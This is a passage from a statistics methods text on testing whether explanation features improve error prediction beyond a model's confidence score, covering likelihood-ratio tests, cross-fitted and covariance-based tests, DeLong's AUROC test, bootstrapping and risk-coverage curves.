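Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, compare Shapley values with LOCO (Leave Out COvariates), which is the rise in prediction error when a feature is dropped from the full model. If a feature with no effect of its own is a perfect copy of features that do have effects, its LOCO value is zero, but its Shapley value can be large. They also note that LOCO gives zero to an important feature if another feature duplicates it, so a reader may wrongly conclude that the outcome doesn't depend on it. Zero is correct for a feature that duplicates the confidence score, because the feature adds no information to the score. But explanation features often duplicate one another as well, and dropping them one at a time could give zero for each even if together they add a lot, so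 researchers should drop all of E at once.

### What breaks with hundreds of features

An attribution vector for a long text can have hundreds of entries, and the classical procedure then fails in several ways, the simplest of which is overfitting. By Wilks's theorem, adding k useless features lowers the log loss on the n answers used for fitting by k/(2n) on average. With 100 useless features and 1,000 answers, the apparent gain is 0.05 nats, more than the real gain from flag 1. On new answers, the full model would do about 0.05 nats worse than the baseline.

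The chi-square distribution corrects for this only when the features are few relative to the answers. Sur, Chen and Candès (2017), in *The Likelihood Ratio Test in High-Dimensional Logistic Regression*, generated 4,000 coin-flip outcomes and 1,200 unrelated random features, and tested each feature by dropping it from the full model. Over 400 repetitions, the p-values were far too small. They proved that in this setting D follows a chi-square distribution multiplied by a factor that depends on the ratio of features to cases. At a ratio of 0.3 the factor is about 1.5, which raises the false-positive rate of a nominal 5% test to about 11%, and that of a 0.1% test to about 0.7%. The theorem covers tests that drop a few features from a large model. Dropping all the features one after another also inflates the total D, because each removal adds more than Wilks's theorem allows for.

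With still more features, some weighted sum of the predictors may put every right answer on one side of a line and every wrong answer on the other. Scaling up the weights then always improves the fit, so they grow without limit and the fit has no finite solution. Statisticians call this separation. A single rare feature can cause a milder form. If a flag appears on 12 answers and all 12 are wrong, its weight also grows without limit. Fitting software stops at some large weight with an even larger standard error, so the Wald test fails to detect the flag's effect even though every flagged answer was wrong.

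*The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2018) calculates when separation occurs for normally distributed features. If the features are unrelated to the outcome and the two outcomes are equally common, the data separate once there are more than 0.5 features per case. If 90% of cases share one outcome, the threshold drops to about 0.255. For a model that is right 75% of the time, the formula gives about 0.42, so roughly 420 columns of random numbers would be enough to separate the 250 errors from the 750 correct answers in a set of 1,000. The threshold falls further when the features help predict the outcome, as a confidence score does.

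The usual remedy is to penalise large weights. Ridge regression penalises the sum of squared weights, and the lasso penalises the sum of their absolute values, which sets many weights to exactly zero. But a penalty on all predictors also shrinks the weight on C. The full model then makes less use of the confidence score than an unpenalised baseline does, and may predict errors less accurately even if E adds information. Penalising both models can create the opposite error, because the full model can spread the weight on C across features in E that re-encode it. Under ridge regression, a weight of 2 on C adds 4 to the penalty, but weights of 0.5 on C and each of three exact copies add only 4 × 0.25 = 1. The full model can therefore keep more of the confidence signal than the baseline, which makes E appear to add information when it only repeats C. To avoid both errors, researchers can leave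 C unpenalised in both models, or enter the baseline's fitted log-odds in the full model as a fixed term and penalise only the weights on E.

### Scoring both models on held-out answers

The replacement for the likelihood-ratio test keeps the two nested models but drops the chi-square distribution and the straight-line assumption. Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues (2021), in *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance*, define the importance of a group of features as the difference in performance between the best possible predictor that uses all the features and the best possible predictor that does without the group. The definition doesn't mention any particular algorithm, so researchers can estimate it with random forests, neural networks or any other learner. Performance can mean log loss, R², accuracy or AUROC. For log loss, the estimate takes these steps:

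1. Divide the answers at random into K folds, for example five.
2. Set one fold aside. Train the baseline learner (C only) and the full learner (C and E) on the other folds.
3. For each answer i in the held-out fold, compute dᵢ, the baseline's loss minus the full model's loss.
4. Repeat until every fold has been held out once.
5. Average the dᵢ over all answers. The standard error is their standard deviation divided by √n.

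Cross-fitting scores both learners only on answers they were not trained on, so useless features no longer create a gain. Williamson and colleagues therefore don't need to limit how complex the learners are, but they do need the learners' errors to shrink faster than n^(−1/4). This slow rate is enough because the best predictor minimizes the expected loss, and the loss curve is flat at its minimum. A predictor that is off by a small amount δ raises the expected loss by only about δ², so errors in the learners barely affect the estimated gain.

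For flag 1, if the learners found the true rates, the average dᵢ would be 0.038 nats with a standard error of 0.009, giving a 95% interval of about 0.021 to 0.056 nats. Williamson and colleagues divide log loss by the uncertainty with no predictors, which is 0.562 nats here. On that scale, the confidence score removes 11.3% of the uncertainty, and the score and flag together remove 18.0%. The flag's importance is the difference, 6.8 points (the percentages are rounded).

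### The degenerate null

The standard error in step 5 is reliable when E adds something, but not when E adds nothing, which is the case a test has to handle correctly. If P(Z | C, E) equals P(Z | C), the best full predictor and the best baseline are the same function, so each dᵢ would be exactly zero if the learners were perfect. The influence function, which describes how much each case moves the estimate in a large sample, is then zero, and the dᵢ contain only the learners' estimation error. The average gain and its standard error shrink towards zero together, and their ratio need not follow a normal distribution.

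Chen, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Zipper*, give a case simple enough to work through. Each case is a single number y, the baseline always predicts 0, and the full model predicts m, the average of the training data. Under squared error the gain on a test case is y² − (y − m)² = 2my − m². If the true mean is 0 and the standard deviation is σ, the gain averages 2mȳ − m² over n test cases, and its standard error is about 2|m|σ/√n. The ratio is

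± √n ȳ/σ − √n |m|/(2σ),

where the sign is that of m. The first term is a standard normal variable, as a test requires. The second always pulls the ratio down, because it is the price of having estimated m, and it doesn't fade as n grows. With equally large training and test sets, a nominal 5% test rejects only about 2.4% of the time.

The error can also go the other way. Chen and colleagues simulated 500 cases with a yes-or-no outcome and tested two variables that had no effect. At a nominal 5% level, the ordinary cross-fitted test rejected in 0.6% of runs with 5 variables, and in 19.9% with 1,000 variables and the lasso as the learner. A researcher can't tell from the output alone which error to expect. Some methods add random noise to the dᵢ to restore a normal distribution, but researchers have to guess how much to add, and with 1,000 variables this approach rejected in 38.6% of runs.

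### Separate samples and the Zipper

Williamson and colleagues avoid the problem by never scoring the two models on the same answers. Their test has four steps:

1. Divide the answers into an even number of folds, and assign half the folds to the full model and half to the baseline.
2. For each fold, train its assigned model on all the other folds and record its losses on the held-out answers.
3. Average the full model's losses over its folds and the baseline's losses over its own, and subtract.
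4. Compute the standard error as √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂), where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two sets of losses and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of answers. Divide, and compare the ratio with a standard normal distribution.

The two averages come from different answers, so their difference varies from sample to sample even if the two predictors are identical. This variation gives the ratio its normal distribution. One exception is when C and E together give no information about correctness, because each model's own influence function is then also zero on scales such as R².

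Using separate samples for the two models greatly reduces the test's power, because most of the variation in the loss comes from which answers happen to be wrong. Scoring both models on the same answers cancels that variation. For flag 1, with 500 answers for each model, separate samples raise the standard error from 0.009 to 0.033. The expected ratio of the gain to its standard error is then only 1.2, so the test would detect this useful flag about 31% of the time, and it would take roughly 4,600 answers to raise that to 80%. *The Projected Covariance Measure for assumption-lean variable significance testing* (Lundborg, Kim and colleagues, 2024) shows that the problem persists at any sample size. The smallest gain that separate samples can detect shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so finding a gain ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many answers.

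The same framework can test whether the gain exceeds a chosen minimum, such as 0.01 nats, rather than zero. This test is often more useful in very large samples, since almost any feature will add a tiny amount. It still needs separate samples because the true gain may be zero.

The Zipper method of Chen and colleagues recovers most of the lost power by letting the two samples overlap. A slider parameter τ between 0 and 1 sets the amount of overlap.

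1. Divide the answers into K folds and train both learners on all but one of them, as in cross-fitting.
2. Divide the held-out fold into two samples, A and B, that share a proportion τ of their answers.
3. Score the full model on A and the baseline on B.
4. Average the difference over the folds to get the estimated gain, ψ.
5. Estimate the variance as ν² = (1 − τ)(σ₁² + σ₂²), where σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances of the two models' losses. Reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level if √(n/(2 − τ)) · ψ/ν is above 1.645.

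If E adds nothing, the two models' losses on the shared answers cancel, so the variation the test needs comes from the answers outside the overlap. The samples are fully separate at τ = 0 and identical at τ = 1, where the null is degenerate again. Chen and colleagues suggest choosing τ so that about 50 answers in each sample fall outside the overlap, with τ no higher than 0.9. With 1,000 answers the cap applies, so the full model alone scores about 91 answers, the baseline alone scores 91, and both score the other 818.

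For flag 1, the expected ratio rises from 1.2 to 4.9, and the chance of detection rises from 31% to about 98%. In the simulations with two irrelevant variables, the Zipper rejected the null hypothesis in 3.7% of runs with 5 variables and 5.6% of runs with 1,000. The variance formula in step 5 is correct only if the gain is zero, so a confidence interval for the gain needs an extra term to account for the shared answers.

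### Covariance of residuals

A different approach avoids subtracting two losses altogether. If E adds nothing to C, then whatever C fails to predict about correctness is unrelated to whatever C fails to predict about E. Shah and Peters (2019), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, turn this into a test, the generalised covariance measure. For a single feature:

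1. Regress Z on C with any learner, and keep the residuals (Z minus its prediction).
2. Regress E on C, and keep those residuals too.
3. Multiply the two residuals for each answer.
4. Divide the average product by its standard error, and compare the ratio with a standard normal distribution.

With flag 2 the average product is zero. With flag 1 it is −0.05 and the ratio is −7.7, because answers with the flag are right less often than their confidence predicts. The method avoids the degenerate null because the products still vary from answer to answer when their true average is zero.

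However, the measure can miss a feature whose effects cancel out. Kook and Lundborg (2024), in *Algorithm-agnostic significance testing in supervised learning with multimodal data*, give the example of an outcome that depends on the square of a normally distributed feature. High and low values of the feature both raise the outcome, so its covariance with the outcome is zero. Explanation length would behave this way if very short and very long explanations both went with errors. Shah and Peters handle a long list of features by comparing the largest ratio with the largest value expected by chance, but the measure still needs one regression for every feature, which can be impractical when there are thousands.

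The projected covariance measure of Lundborg and colleagues solves both problems by first learning which combination of features to test. In outline:

1. Split the answers into two halves.
2. On the first half, train a full model of Z on C and E, and a baseline on C. Subtract the baseline's prediction from the full model's, and divide by an estimate of the variance of Z given C and E. The result is a formula that turns any answer's C and E into one score, which is high if the explanation makes the answer look more reliable than its confidence suggests.
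3. On the second half, compute this score for every answer. Regress Z on C and keep the residuals, then regress the score on C and keep those residuals.
4. Multiply the two residuals for each answer, and divide the average product by its standard error. Reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level if the ratio is above 1.645.

The test still works when E adds nothing, even though the score from step 2 is then pure noise and close to zero, which resembles the degenerate null. We can see why in a linear model, where the learned score is the feature multiplied by an estimated weight, plus terms in C that step 3 removes. The small weight multiplies every product in step 4, so it appears in both the average and the standard error and cancels, except for its sign, which comes from the other half of the data. Lundborg and colleagues prove that the normal distribution also holds in much more general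 settings if the regressions are accurate enough.

For flag 1, the expected ratio with 500 test answers is about 5.3. The method can also detect smaller gains than is possible with separate samples. In linear models the smallest detectable gain shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so detecting a gain ten times smaller takes only about ten times as many answers. The test checks whether the average of Z changes with E once C is known. For some outcomes this is narrower than checking whether the whole distribution changes, but for a yes-or-no outcome such as correctness the two are equivalent.

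The result depends on how the data happened to be split, so Lundborg and colleagues recommend averaging the ratio over several random splits. Kook and Lundborg use 5 to 10. Keeping the 1.645 threshold for the average is usually cautious, but a guarantee that covers every case requires a threshold about 25% higher, 2.06. The lasso can also set every weight on E to zero in step 2, which makes the score zero for every answer and the test uninformative. To avoid this, Lundborg and colleagues suggest leaving part of E unpenalised, such as its first principal component, the weighted sum of the features that varies most.

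No step predicts an individual feature by regression, so E can be a whole image or text that a neural network processes directly. Kook and Lundborg provide R and Python packages for both covariance tests.

### Why every test needs an assumption

All of these tests require sufficiently accurate learners, and no test can avoid that requirement. Shah and Peters proved that if C is continuous, a test that keeps its false-positive rate at or below α for every distribution in which E adds nothing will also reject with probability at most α for any distribution in which E adds something. Such a test is no better than ignoring the data and rejecting at random with probability α. This holds at every sample size, even if E and Z are binary.

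The proof works by encoding E in C. Suppose the confidence score has many decimal places, and a flag like flag 1 increases the error rate. Suppose we then set the tenth decimal place of each score to 1 if the flag is raised and to 0 if it is not. The altered score now contains the flag's value, so the flag adds nothing to it and the null hypothesis is true. But the altered data are almost identical to the original data, so a test that rejects the null hypothesis on the original data will reject it about as often on the altered data, where rejecting is a mistake.

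The theorem does not apply to the running example because its confidence score has only two levels. Within each level, a researcher can shuffle the flags among the answers many times and see how often chance produces as large a difference in error rates. Combining the results across levels gives a valid test without further assumptions. Softmax probabilities rarely repeat, so almost no answers share a confidence score and the flags cannot be shuffled this way.

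For continuous scores, users must assume that their learners can capture how the true error rate varies with C, and that this rate does not depend in any important way on C's distant decimal places. Shah and Peters make this precise for the generalised covariance measure by requiring the product of the mean squared errors of two regressions, Z on C and E on C, to shrink faster than 1/n. Because the two errors are multiplied, each regression can be fairly rough. Suppose both regressions in the running example were off by 0.05 for every answer, in the same direction. With 1,000 answers, the false-positive rate for flag 2 would rise from 5% to only about 7%. If the errors stayed that large with 10,000 answers, it would reach about 26%, so larger samples require more accurate regressions.

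The assumption is milder here than in most uses of these tests, because C is a single number. Shah and Peters note that a function of one variable with a bounded slope can be estimated faster than their condition requires. A researcher who is still unsure can simulate new outcomes for the same answers from the fitted baseline model, so that E adds nothing, and run the whole test on them, repeating both steps several hundred times. If the test rejects much more than 5% of the time, the learners are not accurate enough for that data set. A rate near 5% is reassuring but not conclusive, because the simulated error rates follow a curve that the baseline learner can already fit.

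## Gains in AUROC

The gain in AUROC is the AUROC of the full model minus the AUROC of the baseline model, with both models scored on the same answers. It measures how much better a user could sort right answers from wrong ones, which a test statistic and a drop in log loss do not.

### Computing the gain

The 750 right and 250 wrong answers in the running example form 187,500 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Confidence alone ranks the right answer higher in 48% of the pairs and the wrong answer higher in 8%, and the two tie in the other 44%. Ties count half, so the AUROC is 0.48 + 0.22 = 0.70.

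The full model with flag 1 has four scores instead of two. The table's last two columns give the share of the 250 wrong answers that a right answer in each group outranks, with ties again counting half.

| Confidence | Flag 1 | Full model's score | Right | Wrong | Outranked, baseline | Outranked, full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | not raised | 0.95 | 380 | 20 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| 0.6 | not raised | 0.75 | 150 | 50 | 0.40 | 0.82 |
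| 0.9 | raised | 0.70 | 70 | 30 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| 0.6 | raised | 0.50 | 150 | 150 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

The last two columns average 0.700 and 0.772 over the 750 right answers, a gain of 0.072. Most of the gain (0.067) comes from breaking ties between answers with the same confidence. The other 0.005 comes from moving the unflagged low-confidence answers above the flagged high-confidence ones. A continuous confidence score leaves almost no ties, so a feature can raise the AUROC only by changing the order of the answers. With flag 2, the full model gives each answer the same score as the baseline does, so the AUROC stays at 0.70, with no gain.

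AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. The logistic model with a single weight for flag 1 scores the two middle groups at 0.79 and 0.77 instead of 0.75 and 0.70. The order doesn't change, so the AUROC is still 0.772, although the likelihood-ratio statistic falls from 76.3 to 69.1. If accuracy doesn't rise steadily with confidence, a flexible baseline model can rank answers better than the raw score, and that improvement should count towards the baseline. As with log loss, researchers should compute both AUROCs on held-out answers.

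### Features that overlap with confidence, and features that correct it

A signal's own AUROC does not measure how much it adds to confidence. Flag 1 alone has an AUROC of 0.713, slightly above the 0.700 of confidence alone, but an exact copy of the confidence score would also reach 0.700 and add nothing. The warning sign that appeared equally often on right and wrong answers has an AUROC of exactly 0.50 on its own, but together with confidence it reaches 0.74, a gain of 0.04 over confidence alone.

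Sabroso-Lasa, Esteban and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the role of correlation among markers in prediction models*, give a formula that covers both cases. Suppose that C and E are normally distributed with standard deviation 1 among right answers and among wrong answers, and that their correlation within each group is ρ. Let μ_C and μ_E be the amounts by which the averages of C and E differ between the two groups. The best weighted sum of C and E then has

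AUROC = Φ(√[(μ_C² + μ_E² − 2ρμ_Cμ_E) / (2(1 − ρ²))]),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the feature is useless alone, μ_E is zero and the formula reduces to Φ(|μ_C| / √(2(1 − ρ²))). This exceeds the AUROC of confidence alone whenever ρ isn't zero, whatever its sign.

The gain arises because the feature tracks part of the noise in the confidence score. Suppose a classifier reports lower confidence on dark photographs but is right just as often on them. A heat-map feature that responds only to brightness would not predict errors by itself, but the full model could use it to correct the confidence scores for darkness.

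The formula also covers re-encoding. The gain is zero when μ_E = ρμ_C, that is, when the feature differs between right and wrong answers exactly as much as its correlation with confidence implies. The figures below apply the formula to a confidence score with an AUROC of 0.80.

| AUROC of the feature alone | Correlation with confidence | AUROC of both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.800 | 0 |
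| 0.50 | 0.5 or −0.5 | 0.834 | 0.034 |
| 0.66 | 0.5 | 0.800 | 0 |
| 0.66 | 0 | 0.827 | 0.027 |
| 0.66 | −0.5 | 0.901 | 0.101 |

Sabroso-Lasa and colleagues cite an example from ovarian cancer, with 28 markers that could supplement the standard blood marker CA125. The one that raised the AUROC most when added to CA125 had an AUROC of only 0.598 on its own, while others reached about 0.8. It was also the only one negatively correlated with CA125.

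The formula assumes normally distributed scores. When Sabroso-Lasa and colleagues simulated strongly skewed markers, they found no clear rule about which correlations help. Softmax probabilities often bunch near 1, so the formula works better after a transformation such as the log-odds. Even then, it only approximates what a fitted model will achieve.

### Why strong baselines leave little to gain

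Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, measured how much confidence adds to stimulus strength, a known measure of difficulty. They showed multimodal language models simple images and asked, for example, which of two noise patches had higher contrast or whether a shape was more angular or more round. Stimulus strength is how far an image lies from the point where the two answers are equally good, and confidence is the gap between the two answers' logits. Confidence is usually the baseline, but here it is added to stimulus strength. The calculation is the same.

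| Model and task | Trials | AUROC, strength alone | AUROC, confidence alone | AUROC, both | Gain from confidence | Likelihood-ratio statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B, contrast | 63,500 | 0.952 | 0.958 | 0.970 | 0.018 | 2,118.1 |
| Gemma 4 12B, shape | 14,520 | 0.908 | 0.815 | 0.922 | 0.014 | 268.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B, shape | 12,820 | 0.740 | 0.771 | 0.810 | 0.071 | 1,054.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B, size | 18,960 | 0.612 | 0.664 | 0.675 | 0.063 | 1,042.0 |

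Gemma 4 on contrast has the largest test statistic but one of the smallest gains in AUROC, 0.018. Part of the reason is the number of trials, since its log loss drops by only 0.017 nats per trial, against 0.041 nats for Gemma 3 on shape. The baseline accounts for much of the rest. Stimulus strength alone orders 95.2% of the contrast pairs correctly for Gemma 4, so the largest possible gain is 0.048, and adding confidence achieves 38% of it. For Gemma 3 on size, the gain of 0.063 is more than three times as large but is only 16% of the possible gain.

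The formula for normal distributions gives the same pattern. Suppose a feature has an AUROC of 0.60 and is unrelated to confidence both among right answers and among wrong ones. It adds 0.040 to a confidence score with an AUROC of 0.60, 0.020 to one at 0.70, 0.010 to one at 0.80 and 0.002 to one at 0.95. A given value of the feature multiplies the odds of a right answer by the same factor in every case. A gain of 0.01 can therefore mean a weak feature or a strong baseline. Readers can't tell which if a paper reports the gain without the baseline's AUROC.

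The table also gives the gains in the usual order, with confidence as the baseline. For Gemma 4, adding stimulus strength to confidence raises the AUROC by 0.012 on contrast and by 0.107 on shape, where confidence alone reaches only 0.815. In a further experiment, Kumaran and colleagues let Qwen 2.5 7B withhold its answers to the contrast questions. Stimulus strength alone predicted these abstentions with an AUROC of 0.796, but adding it to confidence raised the AUROC by only 0.003, from 0.840 to 0.843, because confidence already contained most of the information in stimulus strength.

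### DeLong's test

An estimated gain needs a margin of error. The usual method comes from DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson (1988), in *Comparing the areas under two or more correlated receiver operating characteristic curves*. An estimated AUROC is a form of the Mann–Whitney statistic, which takes every pair with one member from each of two groups and counts how often the member from the first group scores higher. The AUROCs of the baseline and full models are two such statistics for the same answers, so they are correlated, and the test has to allow for this. The procedure is:

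1. For each right answer, compute the share of wrong answers it outranks under the full model, and subtract the same share under the baseline. Call the result a.
2. For each wrong answer, compute the share of right answers that outrank it under the full model, and subtract the same share under the baseline. Call the result b.
3. The average of a and the average of b both equal the gain. Its standard error is √(s_a²/n_right + s_b²/n_wrong), where s_a and s_b are the standard deviations of a and b.
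4. Divide the gain by its standard error and compare the ratio with a standard normal distribution.

For flag 1, a is 0.06, 0.42, −0.24 or −0.10, the differences between the last two columns of the first table. If the two models were fixed in advance and the 1,000 answers were new, s_a would be 0.198 and s_b 0.182. The standard error of the gain would then be 0.014, the ratio of the gain to its standard error would be 5.3, and the 95% interval for the gain would run from 0.045 to 0.099. Treating the two AUROCs as independent would raise the standard error to 0.022 and reduce the ratio to 3.3.

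The 250 wrong answers contribute 72% of the variance, so precision depends mainly on the number of errors. A model that is right 95% of the time makes only 50 errors in 1,000 answers, so a gain measured on those answers will usually have a wide confidence interval.

### The dispute over nested models

Vickers and colleagues noticed that medical papers often tested the same new marker in two ways and got conflicting results. One paper found that interleukin 6, a blood protein, was significant when added to a model of heart disease (p = 0.03), but that the rise in AUROC from 0.773 to 0.783 was not. In a paper on prostate cancer, body mass index was significant in the regression (p = 0.001), but the rise in AUROC from 0.718 to 0.725 was not (p = 0.6).

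In the simulations they used to check the regression tests, they traced the disagreement to DeLong's test, which they applied to the same patients they had used to fit the models. When the new marker was useless, DeLong's test gave a significant result in at most 0.6% of runs instead of 5%. When the marker had a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, DeLong's test detected it in 10% to 29% of runs, while the likelihood-ratio test detected it in at least 59%. The power of DeLong's test also fell as the baseline improved. With unrelated markers, it fell from 20% for a useless baseline to 10% for the strongest one, while the power of the likelihood-ratio test barely changed (61% and 60%).

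Vickers and colleagues concluded that testing the difference in AUROC between nested models is invalid, and also redundant when the added predictor is tested in the regression. Both tests address the same question, so requiring significance from both only reduces power. They recommend using the regression test alone and reporting AUROCs from cross-validation or independent data to describe the size of the improvement.

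Chen, Samuelson and colleagues (2013), in *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers*, replied that the simulations by Vickers and colleagues misused DeLong's test. The test assumes two fixed models and a test set that wasn't used to fit them, but Vickers and colleagues refitted the models in every run and scored them on the data used to fit them. To simulate the intended use, Chen and colleagues generated scores from two fixed models with equal AUROCs and applied the test 20,000 times in each of several set-ups. It gave a false positive in 4.4% to 5.4% of runs.

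They also disputed the claim that comparisons of AUROCs are inherently weak. If the predictors are normally distributed with the same covariances in both groups, an exact test exists for whether the best possible AUROCs of the two models are equal. With 15 established markers, a useless sixteenth and only 90 patients, that test had a false-positive rate of 5.0%, compared with 10.3% for the likelihood-ratio test. At larger sample sizes, its power was similar to that of the regression tests. Explanation features rarely meet these assumptions, so the exact test is more useful as support for the argument than as a practical tool.

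The two sides are partly considering different hypotheses, as Chen and colleagues point out. A regression test checks whether E would add anything given unlimited training data, while DeLong's test on independent answers checks whether one trained model ranks answers better than another. If E adds nothing, the full model has usually fitted some noise and ranks answers slightly worse than the baseline. A significant gain on independent answers is therefore good evidence that E contains information. The lack of one is weaker evidence that E contains none, because the full model may have had too few answers to learn from. Vickers and colleagues are right that DeLong's test fails on the answers used for fitting, and using it on them is the most likely mistake in practice. Their objection doesn't apply to a separate test set, which is often feasible in error prediction because a benchmark can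 supply thousands of answers that a program can mark.

### Scores from cross-validation

Cross-validation falls between these two cases. No model scores an answer it was trained on, but the models from different folds share most of their training data, and each answer is used to train the models that score the other folds. *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 210 studies in leading journals that compared models with tests based on cross-validation. In 204 of them (97%), the test treated the results as independent.

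To measure the consequences, they drew samples of 100 to 2,000 cases and made two copies of each. They independently scrambled the labels of the same share of cases in each copy, then trained the same algorithm on both. Neither copy could produce a better model on average, so a valid test would have found a difference in 5% of runs. On a forest cover dataset, DeLong's test found a difference in 21% of runs after one round of tenfold cross-validation, and in 77% after 30 rounds.

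Repetition makes the problem worse when the test counts each pair of scores as a separate answer. Thirty rounds on 1,000 answers give 30,000 pairs, and counting them this way makes the standard error about 5.5 times too small. In the running example, a chance gain of 0.01 would then appear to be four standard errors instead of 0.7.

These simulations don't overturn the cross-fitted test of log loss described earlier, which rests on the condition that the learners are accurate enough for training noise to have little effect. That is plausible for a few features and several thousand answers, and doubtful for hundreds of features and 1,000 answers. Outside the safe cases, three alternatives are available:

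- Split the answers once into training and test sets. DeLong's test is then valid, but Zeng and colleagues advise against this for small samples because the result depends heavily on the split.
- Use the corrected resampled t-test on the gains from each fold. It enlarges the standard error on the assumption that the correlation between folds equals the share of data held out. With ten folds, the correction multiplies the standard error by 1.45 for one round and by 5.9 for 30 rounds.
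- Use the SHARP test, which Zeng and colleagues propose. It repeatedly divides the data into halves and cross-validates within each half. The two halves share no cases, so comparing them reveals the true variance. In the simulations this test kept false positives near 5% and had the best power overall, but its models train on less than half of the data.

In cross-validation, computing the AUROC gain within each fold and averaging the results is safer than pooling all the scores, because the models from different folds may put their scores on slightly different scales. Zeng and colleagues also stress that an invalid test doesn't make a finding false, since a large gain may remain significant under a valid test.

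### Bootstrapping questions instead of answers

DeLong's test also requires the answers to be independent of one another, and studies of language models often break this requirement. For example, Mallappa's 8,000 chains came from only 500 problems, with 16 chains each. Chains for the same problem tend to be right or wrong together because some problems are harder than others. If the correlation between chains for the same problem is 0.5, the variance of a simple average such as accuracy is 1 + 15 × 0.5 = 8.5 times what 8,000 independent chains would give, so its standard error is 2.9 times as large.

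Medical researchers face the same problem when they examine both eyes of each patient. *Evaluation of Risk Prediction with Hierarchical Data* describes extensions of DeLong's method for such clusters, including one by Nancy Obuchowski. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, is a simpler alternative. Starting from two fixed models and their scores on held-out answers, it has four steps:

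1. Draw questions at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original test set.
2. Take every answer to each drawn question, together with its scores from both models. A question drawn twice contributes its answers twice.
3. Compute both AUROCs on this sample and subtract.
4. Repeat about 2,000 times. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the gains form a 95% interval.

With one answer per question, this is the ordinary paired bootstrap. It is paired because each answer keeps both of its scores in step 2, so the interval accounts for the correlation between the models, as DeLong's test does. The same grouping applies when researchers split the data for training. If some chains for a problem go into the training set and others into the test set, the full model can learn to recognise the problem, and the gain will include any improvement that comes from recognising it.

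This interval covers only the uncertainty due to the test answers, because the models stay fixed. Refitting both models in every resample would add the uncertainty due to training, but scoring them on the answers used for fitting can make the percentile interval invalid. Wang, Huang and Luedtke (2018) showed this in *Test for Incremental Value of New Biomarkers Based on OR Rules* for a different measure of gain, based on the sum of two accuracy rates. When the new marker was useless, the gain measured on the fitting data was heavily skewed, with a peak at zero. The cross-validated gain had a nearly normal distribution, and they used the bootstrap to estimate its standard deviation instead of using percentiles. Cross-validating inside a resample also requires keeping all copies of a question in the same fold.

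A permutation test is another option for small samples. In *A Permutation Test Approach to Provide Exact Inference for Incremental Gain* (2020), Saha-Chaudhuri, Cheung and Katki reported that their test for the gain in AUROC had error rates and power comparable to those of the likelihood-ratio test.

### When average precision disagrees

Average precision also measures ranking, but it gives more weight to the start of the list. For errors, the list runs from the least to the most trusted answer. For each wrong answer, we take the share of errors among the answers up to and including it, and average precision is the mean of these shares. A random ranking scores about the overall error rate, here 0.25, rather than the 0.5 it would score on AUROC.

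In the running example, counting tied answers together, flag 1 raises the average precision from 0.37 to 0.45 when errors are the target and from 0.84 to 0.89 when right answers are. The AUROC is the same for either target, but average precision is not, so a reported gain in average precision means little unless the paper states the target.

AUROC and average precision can even rank two models in opposite orders. *Is the new model better?* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2020) compares two models that predict ovarian failure in 875 survivors of childhood cancer, 50 of whom had it. One model uses the prescribed radiation dose, and the other replaces it with the dose to the ovaries, so the comparison does not involve adding a predictor. The model based on the dose to the ovaries had a slightly lower AUROC (0.94 against 0.96) but a much higher average precision (0.68 against 0.46). It put 37 women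 in the highest risk group, and 30 of them had ovarian failure. The other model put 13 there, of whom 6 did.

Zhou and colleagues proved that the gains in AUROC and average precision are both weighted averages of the improvement in how well the model separates cases with the outcome from cases without it at each level of risk. The gain in AUROC weights every level equally, while the gain in average precision gives more weight to high-risk levels, especially when the outcome is rare. An explanation feature that identifies a few answers as almost certainly wrong may barely change the AUROC of an accurate model but greatly improve the list of answers a person should check first. If a feature mainly reorders the safest answers, it may greatly improve the AUROC with little effect on that list.

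## Gains in risk at a given coverage

In selective prediction, a user ranks the answers by a score, accepts the top share (the coverage), and passes the rest to a person or discards them. An explanation feature helps the user if it lowers the selective risk at the chosen coverage. Selective risk is the error rate among the accepted answers.

### The risk-coverage curve

A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. In the running example, confidence alone takes only two values, so a user who wants 400 answers must choose them from the 500 that share a score of 0.9. Choosing at random gives an expected risk of 10%. Beyond 50% coverage, the user must add low-confidence answers, which are wrong 40% of the time.

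With flag 1, the full model accepts the four groups from lowest to highest true error rate: 400 answers at 5%, 200 at 25%, 100 at 30% and 300 at 50%.

| Coverage | Risk, confidence alone | Risk, with flag 1 | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10.0% | 5.0% | 5.0 |
| 50% | 10.0% | 9.0% | 1.0 |
| 60% | 15.0% | 11.7% | 3.3 |
| 70% | 18.6% | 14.3% | 4.3 |
| 80% | 21.3% | 18.8% | 2.5 |
| 90% | 23.3% | 22.2% | 1.1 |
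| 100% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 0 |

The gain is 5 points at 40% coverage, falls to 1 point at 50%, and then rises again. At 40%, the flag identifies the safest of the confident answers. At 50%, the full model only replaces 100 flagged confident answers, 30 of them wrong, with 100 unflagged low-confidence ones, 25 of them wrong, which saves 5 errors in 500 answers. At 70%, ranking by confidence alone includes 200 low-confidence answers chosen at random, 80 of them wrong, while the full model includes the 200 unflagged ones, 50 of them wrong. Flag 2 leaves the curve unchanged at every coverage.

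Reporting only the gain at 50% coverage would make flag 1 look nearly useless, and reporting only the gain at 40% would make it look excellent. Averages over the curve can mislead in the same way. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026), a paper on uncertainty in classifiers, notes that a policy can have the better average because it does better at coverages of 50–70%, yet do worse at the 80% a user needs. This happened in one of the paper's own experiments.

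### AURC, excess AURC and AUGRC

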